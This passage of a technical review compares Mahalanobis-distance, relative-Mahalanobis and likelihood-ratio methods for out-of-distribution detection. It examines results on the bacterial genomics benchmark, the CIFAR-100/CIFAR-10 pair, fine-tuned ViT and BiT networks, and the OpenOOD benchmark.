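The researchers traced the failure to GC-content, the percentage of letters in a fragment that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and strongly affects the likelihood. Suppose a model had learned only that G and C each make up 35% of letters, and A and T 15% each. A fragment with 150 Gs and Cs would then have a log-likelihood about 21 higher than one of the same length with 125, whichever genera they came from. Differences of that size can easily hide the patterns that distinguish one genus from another.

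The remedy treats each fragment as a mixture of two independent parts, a background x_B that follows general statistics such as GC-content and a semantic part x_S that carries the patterns of the known genera. The likelihood is then the product p(x_B) p(x_S). If a second model p₀ describes the background as well as p does, but knows much less about the patterns, the background cancels in the ratio:

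log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

A low ratio suggests an unfamiliar fragment. In practice, nobody can mark which letters belong to which part, so the method must get p₀ another way.

### Training the background model on damaged DNA

Ren and colleagues trained p₀ with the same architecture on altered copies of the training fragments. To imitate genetic mutation, they gave each letter a probability μ of changing to a random other letter. With μ = 0.1, about 25 of the 250 letters change. A ten-letter pattern survives intact only 35% of the time, while the GC-content of a fragment that starts at 60% falls to about 58.7% on average. The method requires changes like these, which destroy patterns but leave the overall composition nearly the same.

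The researchers could also add a penalty on large weights, with strength λ, to keep the background model from learning too much detail. They chose μ and λ on the 60 validation genera. If both are too small, the two models are nearly the same and their ratio carries little information. If both are too large, the background model learns nothing useful. The best combination, μ = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴, gave an AUROC of 77.5% on the validation genera and 75.5% on the test genera.

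No other method in the 2019 comparison did as well. MSP reached 63.4%, an average over 20 separately trained classifiers reached 69.5%, and the plain distance reached 52.5%, barely above chance. The ratio's AUROC for a new genus also rose more consistently with the genetic distance to the nearest known genus, as one would expect of a novelty score (a correlation of 0.57, against 0.28 for the 20 classifiers).

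The ratio wasn't better for every genus, and averages on this benchmark don't show the large differences between genera. For *Lelliottia*, one of the new genera genetically closest to the known ones, the ratio had an AUROC of 53.5% and the 20 classifiers had 86.6%. For *Dietzia*, the ratio had 79.6% and the classifiers had 30.6%, which is worse than guessing.

The same correction worked on images. A generative model trained on small pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than the clothing, because the likelihood depended mostly on how many pixels were black. The ratio raised the AUROC for detecting the digits from 8.9% to 99.4%.

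The relative distance, which takes its ratio between Gaussians, needs neither a mutation rate nor a sequence model.

### Results for the relative distance

In 2021 Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance on features from two kinds of network. One was a convolutional network, trained from scratch, that slides 2,000 filters, each 20 letters long, along the DNA fragment. The other was a BERT-style transformer, first trained on unlabelled DNA to predict hidden letters. It predicted 48.35% of them correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team then fine-tuned the transformer to classify fragments into the ten genera.

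| Network | Plain distance | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| BERT, pre-trained only | 48.46% | 60.36% | none |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

The pre-trained BERT has no MSP because it has no classification layer yet. The figures for the trained networks come from the end of training.

Subtracting the background distance improves on the plain distance by 12 to 16 points in every row. With ten classes, at most nine of this BERT's 512 feature directions can affect the relative distance, so a large gain is plausible if the new genera differ from the old ones mainly in those nine.

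The gain over MSP is much smaller, at 2.45 points on the convolutional network and 0.02 points on the fine-tuned BERT. The BERT gain is less than the standard deviation of 0.03 that Fort and colleagues measured for MSP across three training runs of such a network. On BERT, the relative distance improves on the plain distance, but MSP does equally well without fitting any Gaussian.

Neither network's relative distance reaches the 2019 ratio's 75.5%. However, the ratio requires two additional sequence models, as well as real or simulated data for choosing the second model's settings.

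### The plain distance gets worse as training continues

The figures above depend on when training stops. As the convolutional network trained, the AUROC of the plain distance rose quickly to 66.19% at step 50,000, then fell to 53.10% by step 500,000. Test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71% over the same period. The AUROC of the relative distance rose with accuracy and levelled off when accuracy did.

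Fine-tuning BERT produced the same pattern on a larger scale. The plain distance peaked early at 77.49%, when test accuracy was 83.97%, and fell to 55.87% by the end, when accuracy was 89.84%.

| Network and checkpoint | Test accuracy | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, step 50,000 | 82.20% | 66.19% |
| Convolutional, step 500,000 | 85.71% | 53.10% |
| BERT, early peak | 83.97% | 77.49% |
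| BERT, end of fine-tuning | 89.84% | 55.87% |

For the convolutional network, the relative distance at the end of training (68.98%) beats the plain distance even at its peak. But for BERT, the plain distance peaks more than five points above the relative distance's final 72.04%. The relative distance's advantage for BERT is stability, which makes it safe to train to the end.

Ren and colleagues describe this decline but don't test a cause. Memorisation may explain it. At step 500,000 the convolutional network classified 99.96% of its training fragments correctly but only 85.71% of the test fragments, so the features of training fragments probably cluster more tightly than those of new fragments from the same genera. The tied covariance, which is estimated from the training fragments, would then be too small. Test fragments from both known and unseen genera would seem far from every class,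 and the real difference between the two groups could be too small to detect against the noise. In shared directions the background covariance would be too small by the same amount, so the error would cancel in the relative distance. This explanation fits the convolutional results but is still a conjecture.

The instability also makes published results hard to compare. For the plain distance with convolutional networks on this benchmark, the 2019 paper reports 52.5%, the 2021 paper reports 53.10%, and Fort and colleagues, who picked a favourable checkpoint, report 64.75%. A new detector could look much better or worse depending on which of these numbers it is compared with.

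### Choosing a checkpoint without OOD data

The plain distance works very well at its peak, but without unfamiliar data it is hard to know when to stop training. Accuracy on held-out familiar fragments, the usual criterion, leads to the wrong checkpoint because it was higher at the end of training than at the peak.

The gap between training and test accuracy, a common sign of memorisation, doesn't show when the plain distance performs best either. When the plain distance's performance peaked, training accuracy was already 6.4 points above test accuracy on the convolutional network but 1.4 points below it on BERT.

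Fort and colleagues obtained the 77.49% by selecting the checkpoint with the validation genera. These differ from the test genera, so the selection did not use test data, but it requires a laboratory to have DNA from dozens of genera outside its training classes. Such a laboratory could also train on that DNA, either as extra known classes or as examples of unfamiliar input.

Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on BERT's features with one fragment from each of the 60 test genera, and the AUROC rose from 76.73% to 84.36%. With 100 fragments per genus, it reached about 88%. This is an easier problem, because the operator already has samples of the bacteria that will turn up later. Still, the results show that a few known outliers can improve detection more than the choice between distances does.

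Simulated OOD data is a more realistic substitute. In 2019 Ren and colleagues made some by mutating 10% of the bases in familiar validation fragments. They chose 10% because the average identity between bacteria is about 96.4% at the genus level and 90.1% at the family level. Tuning the background model on these fragments gave the same μ and λ as tuning on real new genera.

The precedent is encouraging, but it concerns two settings of a sequence model, not the checkpoint of a classifier. Random mutations may also imitate a new genus poorly. In the same study, a classifier trained to separate familiar fragments from mutated ones had an AUROC of only 63.5% on the real test genera, about the same as MSP. The checkpoint that best detects mutations could therefore be mediocre at detecting new bacteria.

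Stopping early also makes the classifier less accurate. The convolutional network loses 3.5 points of accuracy, which means about a quarter more errors. BERT loses 5.9 points, which raises its error rate by more than half, from 10.2% to 16.0%. Fort and colleagues list the 77.49% beside an accuracy of 89.84%, but according to the 2021 figures the two come from different checkpoints, so no single version of the network achieves both. An operator could keep the early checkpoint to detect novelty and the final one to name the genus, but would then have to run both on every fragment.

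Even the favourable checkpoint is a weak detector in practice. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar fragments, it also flagged 68.22% of the familiar ones. If 700 of 1,000 fragments came from unknown bacteria, in line with the estimates above, the detector would let through 35 of them and about 95 of the 300 familiar fragments. Roughly a quarter of the accepted fragments would still come from unknown bacteria, and the laboratory would have discarded two thirds of the usable data.

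### Later tests in genomics and biology

Later studies of unfamiliar sequences have mostly used other detectors. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) used the bacterial benchmark to test a method that constrains the network's layers and replaces its output layer with a Gaussian process. Each change improved OOD detection over an ordinary network. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) applied models of protein binding on human RNA to viral sequences. It estimated uncertainty from variation among predictions, using dropout, Bayesian networks and ensembles, and all three methods gave higher uncertainty on the viral data. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, which studies chemical marks on DNA, describes molecular data as largely unexplored in this field.

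In *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding*, Fujisawa and Imai (2026) tested the plain Mahalanobis distance, but not the relative distance, using 34,408 sequences of a standard gene fragment from 20 insect genera. They trained a convolutional network for each genus on the species with at least 15 specimens and treated the rarer species as unknown. The plain distance performed about as well as the energy score, which measures the overall size of the logits, and both significantly outperformed MSP.

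Its results also show that, at the full length of 650 base pairs, 6.1% of the specimens from unknown species had exactly the same sequence as a specimen of a known species. At 150 base pairs, 16.1% did. Identical sequences produce identical features, so no score can separate them. The bacterial fragments are also short, at 250 base pairs, but in 2019 Ren and colleagues judged that different genera rarely share gene regions, so this problem probably affects the bacterial benchmark less.

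Fujisawa and Imai observe that a position in the gene may be the same in all known species but different in an unknown one. Such a position does not help classify known species, but it is highly informative about novelty. If a network represented it along a shared direction, the plain Mahalanobis distance would register the difference but the relative distance would not. In their experiments, the regions that mattered for classification matched the variable parts of the gene closely, while the regions that mattered for the energy score matched them less well.

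*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, directly compares the two distances on biomedical images, including surgical video. On the surgical video benchmark, the metric is the area under the precision-recall curve with familiar images as the positive class, where higher is better. The relative distance averaged 47.97 on the near-OOD datasets, against 62.32 for the plain distance, and 12.85 against 14.49 on the far-OOD datasets. Most of the near-OOD gap came from a single dataset, on which the plain distance scored 93.55 and the relative distance 54.44.

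## CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 to analyze the plain Mahalanobis distance direction by direction and see what the subtraction changes. On the same pair, the relative distance does slightly worse than the plain one with a fine-tuned transformer, a clear exception to the method's usual advantage.

### Two sets from one source

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from a collection called 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, each set has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has 600 images in each of 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. The reptile group, for example, consists of crocodiles, dinosaurs, lizards, snakes and turtles.

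CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images share a source and a format, so a detector cannot rely on resolution, colour or style to tell them apart. It has to detect that the subject is new, and the new subjects are often similar to the known ones. For example, CIFAR-100 has leopards, wolves and cattle, which resemble the cats, dogs and horses in CIFAR-10. The truck class in CIFAR-10 includes only big trucks, and CIFAR-100 has a separate class for pickup trucks.

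By 2021, easier tests left little room for improvement. Fort and colleagues noted that, with a network trained on CIFAR-100, several methods came close to an AUROC of 99% at detecting images of house numbers, while the best result for CIFAR-10 images was about 85%. Pairing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 was also convenient, because researchers already trained classifiers on both datasets and could run the test in either direction.

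Detection is harder when CIFAR-100 is the known set. On a network trained from scratch, the plain Mahalanobis distance reached 74.91% there, against 88.49% with CIFAR-10 as the known set. A likely reason is that a foreign image has a hundred clusters to fall near with CIFAR-100 and only ten with CIFAR-10.

Some of the errors come from mistakes in the CIFAR-10 labels. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their detector found most like CIFAR-100. The top two were a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Foxes and kangaroos are CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right about both, and a perfect score on this pair would require reproducing such labelling mistakes. The next images were cars and trucks that resembled buses and streetcars. Many of the CIFAR-10 "automobiles" were vans, which CIFAR-100 includes under buses.

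### Which directions carry the signal

Ren and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to train a Wide ResNet 28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of filters. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) reports that this architecture produces feature vectors with 640 entries.

They then rewrote the plain distance as a sum over the eigenvectors of the tied covariance Σ. These are perpendicular directions along which the deviations from the class means are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λ_d is the variance along the d-th direction. If l_d is the component of z − μ along that direction, then

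(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … + l₆₄₀²/λ₆₄₀

Each term averages 1 over the training images, so a direction in which the features barely vary counts as much as one in which they vary widely.

The researchers sorted the directions from largest eigenvalue to smallest and averaged each term over the test images. In the first 120 directions, the CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger terms than the CIFAR-100 images. In the other 520, the averages were about the same. Those 520 directions contribute roughly four fifths of a typical familiar image's score, and their random variation obscures the difference in the first 120. The AUROC was 74.98%.

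Next, they fitted a one-dimensional background Gaussian along each eigenvector and subtracted its term. If b is the variance of the class means along the direction, and l₀ is the image's deviation from the overall mean, the term becomes

l²/λ − l₀²/(λ + b)

The two parts nearly cancel where b is small compared with λ. The last 520 terms fell to almost zero, but the first 120 still separated the two sets. The relative distance had an AUROC of 81.08%. The paper's results table lists slightly different AUROCs, 74.91% for the Mahalanobis distance and 81.01% for the relative distance, but the gain is 6.10 points in both versions.

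The term-by-term picture simplifies the actual score because the class means can be correlated across these eigenvectors. The full background covariance accounts for those correlations, but separate one-dimensional fits ignore them. With 100 classes, at most 99 directions can affect the relative distance. The figure of 120 can exceed that limit because the eigenvectors are ordered by within-class variance, and the class-separating directions can be spread over more than 99 of them.

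Ren and colleagues conjecture that the first 120 directions distinguish the classes and the rest hold features common to all images. Their simulation supports this only in part, because they built that structure into it. The result on real features is better evidence. The relative distance reached 81% while depending on at most 99 class-separating directions out of 640, so those directions must hold much of the information about novelty in this network.

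### Other ways to remove the noise

If the noise comes from low-variance directions, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Kamoi and Kobayashi had already defined a partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums only a chosen subset of the terms above. Ren and colleagues tried every cut-off on the Wide ResNet. AUROC peaked at 79.72% with the top 76 directions and fell as they added more.

The relative distance did slightly better than the partial distance, and it has no cut-off to choose. The partial distance also had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers picked its cut-off of 76 by looking at the results on CIFAR-10 itself, which an operator could not do. When they instead dropped the high-variance directions and kept the low-variance ones, the AUROC fell.

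A rough calculation suggests that the dropped directions are not pure noise. If the top 76 directions give an AUROC of 79.72% and the other 564 add only independent random variation, the full plain distance should have an AUROC of about 61% by the formula used for the simulation. It reached 75%, so either the low-variance directions carry some signal or real features depart considerably from the independent Gaussian terms the formula assumes.

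Low-variance directions can be better for detecting far-OOD images, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found when they tested a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers. They suggest this is because the last layer of a classifier compares vectors largely by angle, so the features of each class spread outwards from the centre like spokes. In their account, Gaussians with a tied covariance fit these shapes badly, and worst in the directions that matter for classification.

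No single cut-off therefore suits both kinds of input. Published cut-offs for near-OOD images also differ. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* keeps 34 of a Wide ResNet's 640 dimensions, less than half of the 76 that worked best in 2021, though it also trains the network differently.

The marginal distance, which is the distance to the background Gaussian alone, had an AUROC of 52.88% on this pair, close to chance. Subtracting it removes most of the plain distance's random variation but little of the information that separates the two sets. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the marginal distance had an AUROC of 83.81%, so subtracting it also removes useful information. As a result, the relative distance improved only slightly on the plain distance, from 88.49% to 89.71%.

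More flexible models can also replace the two Gaussians. A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a density by reversibly transforming the data into a simple distribution. Ren and colleagues fitted one-layer flows to the classes and another to all the features together.

| Score on the Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 known | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Marginal distance | 52.88% |
| Plain distance | 74.91% |
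| Class flows | 76.10% |
| Class flows minus background flow | 78.34% |
| Partial distance, best cut-off | 79.72% |
| MSP | 80.14% |
| Relative distance | 81.01% |

The flows outperform the Gaussians before the background score is subtracted, but do worse afterward. A plausible cause is that the class and background Gaussians are fitted to the same vectors with the same formula, so their shared parts cancel exactly. The shared parts of separately trained flows aren't guaranteed to cancel, and there are only 500 training images per class.

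The relative distance is less than one point ahead of MSP, both here and with CIFAR-10 as the known set (89.71% against 89.27%), and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. On a network trained from scratch, the subtraction mostly brings the plain distance up to the level of MSP, a simpler baseline.

### Pre-trained networks without fine-tuning

A network trained on a large general collection offers richer features, and Ren and colleagues tested three such networks. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and Big Transfer (BiT), a convolutional ResNet, both learned to classify large collections of photographs. CLIP learned to match images with their captions. They left all three networks unchanged and used the CIFAR images only to fit the Gaussians. MSP cannot be computed here because the networks have no output layer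 for the CIFAR classes.

| Network | Known set | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 84.88% | 89.73% |
| BiT | CIFAR-100 | 81.37% | 84.60% |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 | 86.70% | 89.87% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 71.40% | 81.83% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 83.57% | 91.19% |

The relative distance outperforms the plain distance in every row, by 3 to 13 points, as expected from the algebra. A general-purpose network encodes scenery, lighting, pose and many other things that don't affect the CIFAR labels, and all of them contribute to the plain distance. With 768 features and 100 classes, the subtraction cancels at least 669 directions in the ViT's feature space.

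Better features alone did not make the detector much better. On CIFAR-100, the relative distance with ViT and CLIP features scores within about a point of the 81.01% from the small Wide ResNet.

### Fine-tuning reverses the result

The results change once the network has also learned the known classes. Ren and colleagues gave ViT and BiT a new output layer and fine-tuned each entire network on the known set. They left out CLIP because its training method needs captions.

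| Fine-tuned network | Known set | Plain distance | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BiT | CIFAR-100 | 81.37% | 84.60% | 81.04% |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 | 94.57% | 94.94% | 85.65% |

On the ViT, the plain distance now beats the relative distance in both directions. The scores are near the top of the scale, so even a one-point loss is a large relative increase in errors. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the plain distance misorders 0.13% of pairs and the relative distance 1.18%, about nine times as many. MSP also beats the relative distance in that direction.

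The BiT figures for CIFAR-100 are 81.37% and 84.60% in both tables, before and after fine-tuning. This is almost certainly a copying error, because fine-tuning changed the plain distance's result by almost eight points with the two datasets swapped. The fine-tuned row is probably the genuine one. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the same type of BiT network on CIFAR-100 and measured 81.71% for the plain distance and 81.15% for MSP, close to the 81.37% and 81.04% here. If the other row is the copy, we don't know how BiT's pre-training affects this pair, or whether BiT was the best of the three networks without fine-tuning, as Ren and colleagues concluded.

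The ViT figures also need some caution. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the fine-tuning five times with CIFAR-100 as the known set. The plain distance averaged 91.13%, with a standard deviation of 7.86 points and a best run of 95.23%, so one of the five runs must have fallen below 80%. The 1.33-point gap between the plain and relative distances is small compared with that spread. The gap is probably steadier than either figure, since both scores use the same features and a bad run would tend to lower both, but nobody has shown this for the 2021 networks.

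With CIFAR-10 as the known set, the five runs averaged 97.99% and varied by 0.31 points, and Fort and colleagues reported 98.42%. The 99.87% in the table is well above all of these. The safest reading is that the subtraction no longer helps on a fine-tuned ViT. The evidence that it does harm comes from only two comparisons, both from single networks.

### Does fine-tuning remove the shared features?

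Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes the features that disturbed the plain distance, so most of the remaining features separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They also raise the possibility that pre-training followed by fine-tuning produces features that account for the background without an explicit correction. Either effect would explain why the plain distance on the ViT rose by 27 points on CIFAR-100 while the relative distance rose by only 13.

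"Deletes" cannot be quite right, though. The Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so a feature that fine-tuning shrinks almost to nothing still contributes 1 to the average score, as before. The number of classes also limits how many directions can separate them. With ten classes, the limit is nine, so at least 759 of the ViT's 768 directions remain shared however long the training lasts.

The plain distance can improve through the shared directions only if unfamiliar images begin to deviate in them more than familiar ones do. That could happen if fine-tuning pulls the images of each known class tightly together in every direction but leaves unfamiliar images scattered. The shared directions would then carry signal that the relative distance discards, so the relative distance should perform worse than the plain one, as it did on the ViT. If fine-tuning only removed the noise, the two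 should perform equally well.

Training on labels does not by itself make the gain from subtracting the background Gaussian small. The Wide ResNet was trained only on labelled CIFAR images, and the subtraction still gained 6 points. For the pre-trained BERT network for bacterial DNA, the gain rose from 12 points before fine-tuning to 16 after. On BiT, fine-tuning cut the gain from 3.17 points to 0.37 with CIFAR-10 as the known set, but with CIFAR-100 the gain after fine-tuning is 3.23 points, if the fine-tuned row is genuine.

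A direct test would repeat the eigenvector analysis on the ViT before and after fine-tuning, which the 2021 study does not do. The nearest evidence comes from the larger images of ImageNet, on which Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) compared many pre-trained networks in *Dissecting Mahalanobis*. The relative distance helped most in networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, which agrees with the CIFAR results. They also measured how the variance within and between classes spreads over directions. Fine-tuning tended to raise their measure of separation between classes and preserve their measure of spread within classes.

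That fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning strips out within-class variation. It suggests instead that the class means move apart, which raises the ratio L of between-class to within-class variance in the class-separating directions. In those directions, the relative distance then keeps more of each squared deviation and behaves more like the plain distance. This would shrink the gain, but the shared directions would still cancel, so it doesn't explain a loss. The ImageNet findings may also not carry over to small images with few classes.

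### From 85% to 96%, and the pair today

Fort and colleagues published their results with the plain distance in June 2021, shortly before the relative distance appeared, and the two papers share three authors. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, their fine-tuned ViT-B/16 reached an AUROC of 95.53%, and a hybrid with a ResNet at its input reached 96.23%. The previous best was about 85%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the hybrid wrongly flagged 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 images, compared with 37.73% for MSP.

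Most of that improvement came from the network, and the choice of distance added only a point or two. The plain distance reached 81.71% on a fine-tuned BiT and 95.31% on an MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor the usual kind of convolutions. Labels in pre-training also helped. A ViT pre-trained without them reached 88.78%, and one pre-trained with them reached 93.05% after the researchers stopped its fine-tuning early to match the two models' accuracies.

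The network was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which covers about 21,000 categories, including everyday animals and vehicles. The ten CIFAR-10 classes were absent from fine-tuning, but pre-training very probably included images of horses and ships. A high score on this pair is therefore weaker evidence that the method can detect objects absent from both stages.

Information about the CIFAR-10 classes improved detection further. When Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hybrid's features with one image from each CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC rose to 98.70%, and with ten images per class it reached 99.46%. CLIP, without any fine-tuning, reached 69.49% given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes and 94.68% given the ten CIFAR-10 names as well.

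These results left little room for improvement on the pair with large pre-trained networks, but researchers still use it to compare scores on small ones. *OpenOOD* groups CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, as the near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100. In 2025, Linderman and colleagues measured 55.87% for the plain distance and 77.75% for the relative one on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, a far larger gap than on the Wide ResNet. *MahaVar* (2026), which adds the variance of an input's distances to the different classes, still uses the pair on networks of that size. It compares its score with sixteen others, including the plain distance but not the relative one.

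## The OpenOOD image benchmark, near and far

A detector that does well on the CIFAR pair may fail on other images. By 2023 researchers had written more than 100 papers on OOD detection in six years. According to OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), it was still unclear which methods worked, because evaluations differed from paper to paper. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark behind the leaderboard, runs about 40 methods under one protocol, including the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis distances.

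On convolutional networks, the benchmark results almost everywhere contradict the common claim that the relative distance improves near-OOD detection but worsens far-OOD detection. The claim has some basis in the algebra, since the reversed simulation showed that the subtraction can erase a strong signal.

### Known sets, test sets and rules

Zhang and colleagues built four standard tests, each with its own known classes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 keeps 200 of those classes so that experiments need less computation.

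| Known set | Network | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

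MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, Textures contains surface patterns, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. iNaturalist contains nature photographs, and OpenImage-O contains images selected from a general photo collection.

For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlapped with the known classes. Otherwise, a detector would be penalized for correctly accepting them, as happened with the fox and the kangaroo in the CIFAR pair. Two additional tests add blurred, restyled or newly collected images of the known classes to the familiar set. A detector should accept these images, but all current methods struggle to do so.

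The team trained the ResNet-18 three times on each of the smaller known sets, so those results have a standard deviation. For ImageNet-1K they used one ready-made ResNet-50.

OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate validation images for tuning the detectors' settings. For CIFAR, these are 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories. For ImageNet, they are 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 from OpenImage-O. The categories of the unfamiliar validation images must not appear in the test. The validation images are also used to choose the training checkpoint, which changed the plain Mahalanobis distance's result on bacterial DNA by more than 20 points.

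The plain distance, the relative distance and MSP have no settings to tune, so they gain nothing from the search. Tuned detectors may get a small advantage, because their validation images come from the same collection as one of the test sets, although the categories differ.

### The group averages

The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the sets in each group. The last column covers only post-hoc scores, which work on an already trained classifier.

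| Known set | Group | Plain distance | Relative distance | MSP | Best post-hoc score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 84.20% | 89.80% | 88.03% | 90.64% (KNN) |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 89.72% | 92.20% | 90.73% | 93.48% (VIM) |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 58.69% | 80.15% | 80.27% | 81.05% (largest logit) |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 69.39% | 82.92% | 77.76% | 82.92% (relative distance) |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 61.93% | 82.57% | 83.34% | 83.69% (temperature scaling) |
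| ImageNet-200 | far | 74.72% | 88.06% | 90.13% | 93.90% (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 55.44% | 76.99% | 76.02% | 78.17% (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 74.25% | 86.38% | 85.23% | 95.74% (ASH) |

KNN measures the distance from an input's feature vector to its k-th nearest training vector. VIM combines the logits with a measure of how far the feature vector extends into the directions where training features vary least. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. ASH sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero before computing its score.

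The subtraction raises all eight averages. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K, it adds 20 to 22 points on near-OOD images and 12 to 14 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, where the plain distance already works fairly well, it adds 5.6 and 2.5 points.

The relative distance also makes the CIFAR-10 results more repeatable. Across the three training runs, the near-OOD average had a standard deviation of 2.40 points with the plain distance and 0.28 with the relative distance.

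Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and six different scores rank first across the eight rows. ASH is the best post-hoc score on ImageNet-1K, but on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 it reaches only 75.27%, almost 13 points below MSP. KNN ranks first there but scores seven points below ASH on the near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K.

The relative distance leads only one row, but on near-OOD images it is within 1.2 points of the best post-hoc score for all four known sets, which no other post-hoc score in the comparison achieves. On far-OOD images, it is the best post-hoc score for CIFAR-100 but trails ASH by more than nine points for ImageNet-1K. Some other scores are therefore better for detecting plainly different images with an ImageNet ResNet, but the plain distance is not one of them.

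### A large near-OOD gain that ends level with MSP

Linderman and colleagues reran the CIFAR tests in 2025 on the ResNet-18 networks that OpenOOD distributes. On the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 58.86% to 80.17%, slightly below the 80.33% of MSP.

The 21-point gain therefore shows how badly the plain distance fails on this network, and is weak evidence of whether the relative distance is a strong detector. The result for ImageNet-200 is similar, with the relative distance 0.77 points behind MSP. The relative distance does beat MSP on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, by 1.77 and 0.97 points.

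Seven post-hoc scores fall between 80.15% and 81.05% on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. They include two distances, the energy score and several simple functions of the logits. Such different calculations give nearly the same result probably because the network's features limit performance.

Changing the training raises that limit. Outlier exposure, which also trains the classifier on images from unrelated categories, reached 88.30%. For this test, Zhang and colleagues took those images from 597 ImageNet categories that do not occur in the test sets. *RankOOD* cautions that the method is biased towards the kinds of outliers it has seen in training, so its lead may shrink on other kinds of input.

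### The far-OOD sets one by one

In the same rerun, the relative distance raised the far-OOD average from 69.29% to 82.97% for CIFAR-100 and from 90.15% to 92.42% for CIFAR-10. The subtraction could still hurt detection on one of the four sets in the average, so each set needs checking separately.

The CIFAR rows below come from Linderman and colleagues and use features taken directly from the network. The ImageNet-200 rows come from the supplement to *RankOOD*. The supplement labels them "TinyImageNet", but their averages exactly match Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-200 results.

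| Known set | Far-OOD set | Plain distance | Relative distance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 90.10% | 93.23% | +3.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.17% | 91.96% | +0.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 92.69% | 92.23% | −0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 84.90% | 91.51% | +6.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 67.47% | 79.74% | +12.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.24% | 85.10% | +14.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 76.26% | 83.65% | +7.39 |
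| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 63.18% | 83.40% | +20.22 |
| ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | 75.03% | 90.64% | +15.61 |
| ImageNet-200 | Textures | 79.25% | 86.77% | +7.52 |
| ImageNet-200 | OpenImage-O | 69.87% | 86.77% | +16.90 |

The plain distance wins in one row out of eleven, on Textures with CIFAR-10 as the known set, and by less than half a point. (On transformers the two distances are much closer, as the next section describes.)

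The gain depends on the kind of image. It is largest on ordinary photographs, such as the scenes in Places365 and the mixed subjects in OpenImage-O. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, the subtraction adds 20.2 points on Places365, close to the gains on the near-OOD sets Tiny ImageNet (20.7) and CIFAR-10 (21.9). The benchmark counts scenes as far-OOD because of their content, but with the plain distance, they are as hard to detect as new objects.

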